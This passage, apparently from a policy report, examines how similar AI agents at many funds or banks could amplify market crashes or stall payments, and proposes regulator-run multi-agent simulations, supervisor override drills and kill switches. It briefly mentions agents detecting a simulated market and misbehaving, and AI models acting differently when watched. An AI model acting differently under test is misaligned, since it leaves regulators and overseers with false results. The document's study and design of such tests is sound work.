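With s = 0.08 (an invented figure), one fund turns a fall of 2% into about 2.2%, which looks harmless. Ten funds turn it into 10%. With 13 funds, n × s exceeds 1 and the formula gives no limit, so prices keep falling until somebody else buys. If five of the ten funds use agents that buy as much as the other five sell, the fall stays at 2%. The danger therefore depends on how similar the funds' agents are, which a fund cannot learn by testing only its own agent.

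The Bank has already studied such reactions among human decision-makers. In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, it asked firms across the financial system how they would respond to the same market shock. Investors wanted cash, so they withdrew money from funds, which then sold assets. Banks became more selective about lending against gilts, lent for shorter periods and demanded more collateral. Each decision made sense for the firm that took it but made conditions harder for others.

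People may not do what they said in an exercise when they are losing money. Results also go out of date. Since that exercise, hedge funds have switched from lending cash to borrowing it in the market for loans secured on gilts. If lenders tightened those loans, the funds could now be forced to sell, so the same scenario might have a different outcome.

Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering turmoil caused by AI for its next system-wide scenario but has not decided. The current scenario, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. This tests firms' investments in those companies, but not how the firms' own AI would behave.

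### A simulated market for AI investors

People at a workshop would struggle to predict what their firm's AI agents would do in a market crash, since the agents have probably never been through one. A simulation can test the agents directly. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is building one with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers, dividing money between investments. Under controlled conditions, the researchers will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow simple fixed rules.

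BIS's *Project Logos* is designed to examine what makes its agents act alike, whether stress and uncertainty amplify this similarity, and which interventions change it. The project was still under way in June 2026, and BIS has described its design but no results.

Comparing language models with simple rules is useful because herding is not unique to AI. If every fund follows the rule "sell when the price falls 5%", they will all sell together. Language models might do better, for example by recognising that a fall is temporary, or they might all misread a news report in the same way.

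The answer will depend on the researchers' choices. If they give every manager the same model and nearly the same instructions, they will build herding into the simulation. Real funds have different clients, legal limits and private data, and may use models from several companies. A fair test would vary how many managers share a model and measure how much the fall in prices changes. The researchers also have to decide how strongly prices respond to sales and when other investors step in to buy. In the formula above, reducing s from 0.08 to 0.04 cuts the price fall with ten funds from 10% to 3.3%.

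The agents may also work out that the market is simulated and misbehave because of it, as in Vending-Bench. Breeden has compared AI models to teenagers who act differently when someone is watching, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

Payments raise a similar problem. *From prompts to payments*, a policy brief, reports on simulated tests of an AI agent that manages a bank's cash for large payments. The agent conserved cash sensibly and passed unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. These are good signs for one bank, but conserving cash may cause trouble if every bank's agent does it. Suppose bank A owes £50 million to B, B owes the same to C, and C owes the same to A. Each has £20 million in cash and an agent that waits for incoming money before paying. Nobody pays, although the three debts cancel out exactly. A test with scripted incoming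 payments would not reveal this problem, because the money arrives even if the agent waits.

Some payment systems have software that finds circles of payments that are waiting on one another and settles them together. This software may not help if the agents hold payments back inside their own banks, where the system cannot detect them. To test this, researchers would need several agents whose payments depend on each other.

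### Bringing the firms' own agents together

A regulator could combine the system-wide exercise with a simulated market. The following design is only a suggestion:

1. The regulator sends every fund the same starting prices and news.
2. Each fund runs its agent in its own staging copy, with its real instructions and limits, and returns only the trades that the agent would make.
3. The regulator adds up the trades, calculates new prices and sends them back.
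4. The funds repeat this for several simulated days.

The funds' agents react to one another's trades, and no fund has to reveal its model or its clients' data to a competitor. To turn this into an AI failure exercise, the regulator could pick one widely used model and have every fund that relies on it feed its agent the same misreading of a news report. It would then compare the prices with those from a run without the fault.

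The price calculation would still be an assumption, as in Project Logos. The regulator could test several versions, with buyers who arrive early, late or not at all. If the fault causes a crash in all of them, the result is fairly convincing. If it causes a crash only when nobody buys, the regulator knows which assumption to investigate, perhaps with data from autumn 2022 and spring 2026.

Part of the exercise could test human supervisors. Each fund's staff would see their agent's trades and decide when to override it, without knowing whether that run contained the fault. A supervisor who sees only one fund's trades may find nothing wrong, because selling after bad news is normal. The regulator might be the first to notice that 30 funds are making the same trade, so it should also practise deciding whom to call and what to say.

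The authorities could also use the simulation to test emergency measures. 信報財經新聞 reports that the Bank and its partners are considering circuit breakers or kill switches, which would restrict or stop trading across the market if faulty AI caused a crash. A pause gives people time to correct a misread report, but if nobody corrects it, the agents may submit the same orders when trading resumes. A kill switch may also stop agents that were buying.

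Testing for AI failure in the real market would put the public's savings at risk. Regulators do allow narrower live tests. EU rules, for instance, require some financial firms to let security testers attack their live production systems, but the testers target one firm at a time and can stop if something goes wrong. The organisers of a market-wide test would have no similar way to stop a fall in prices once it had started.
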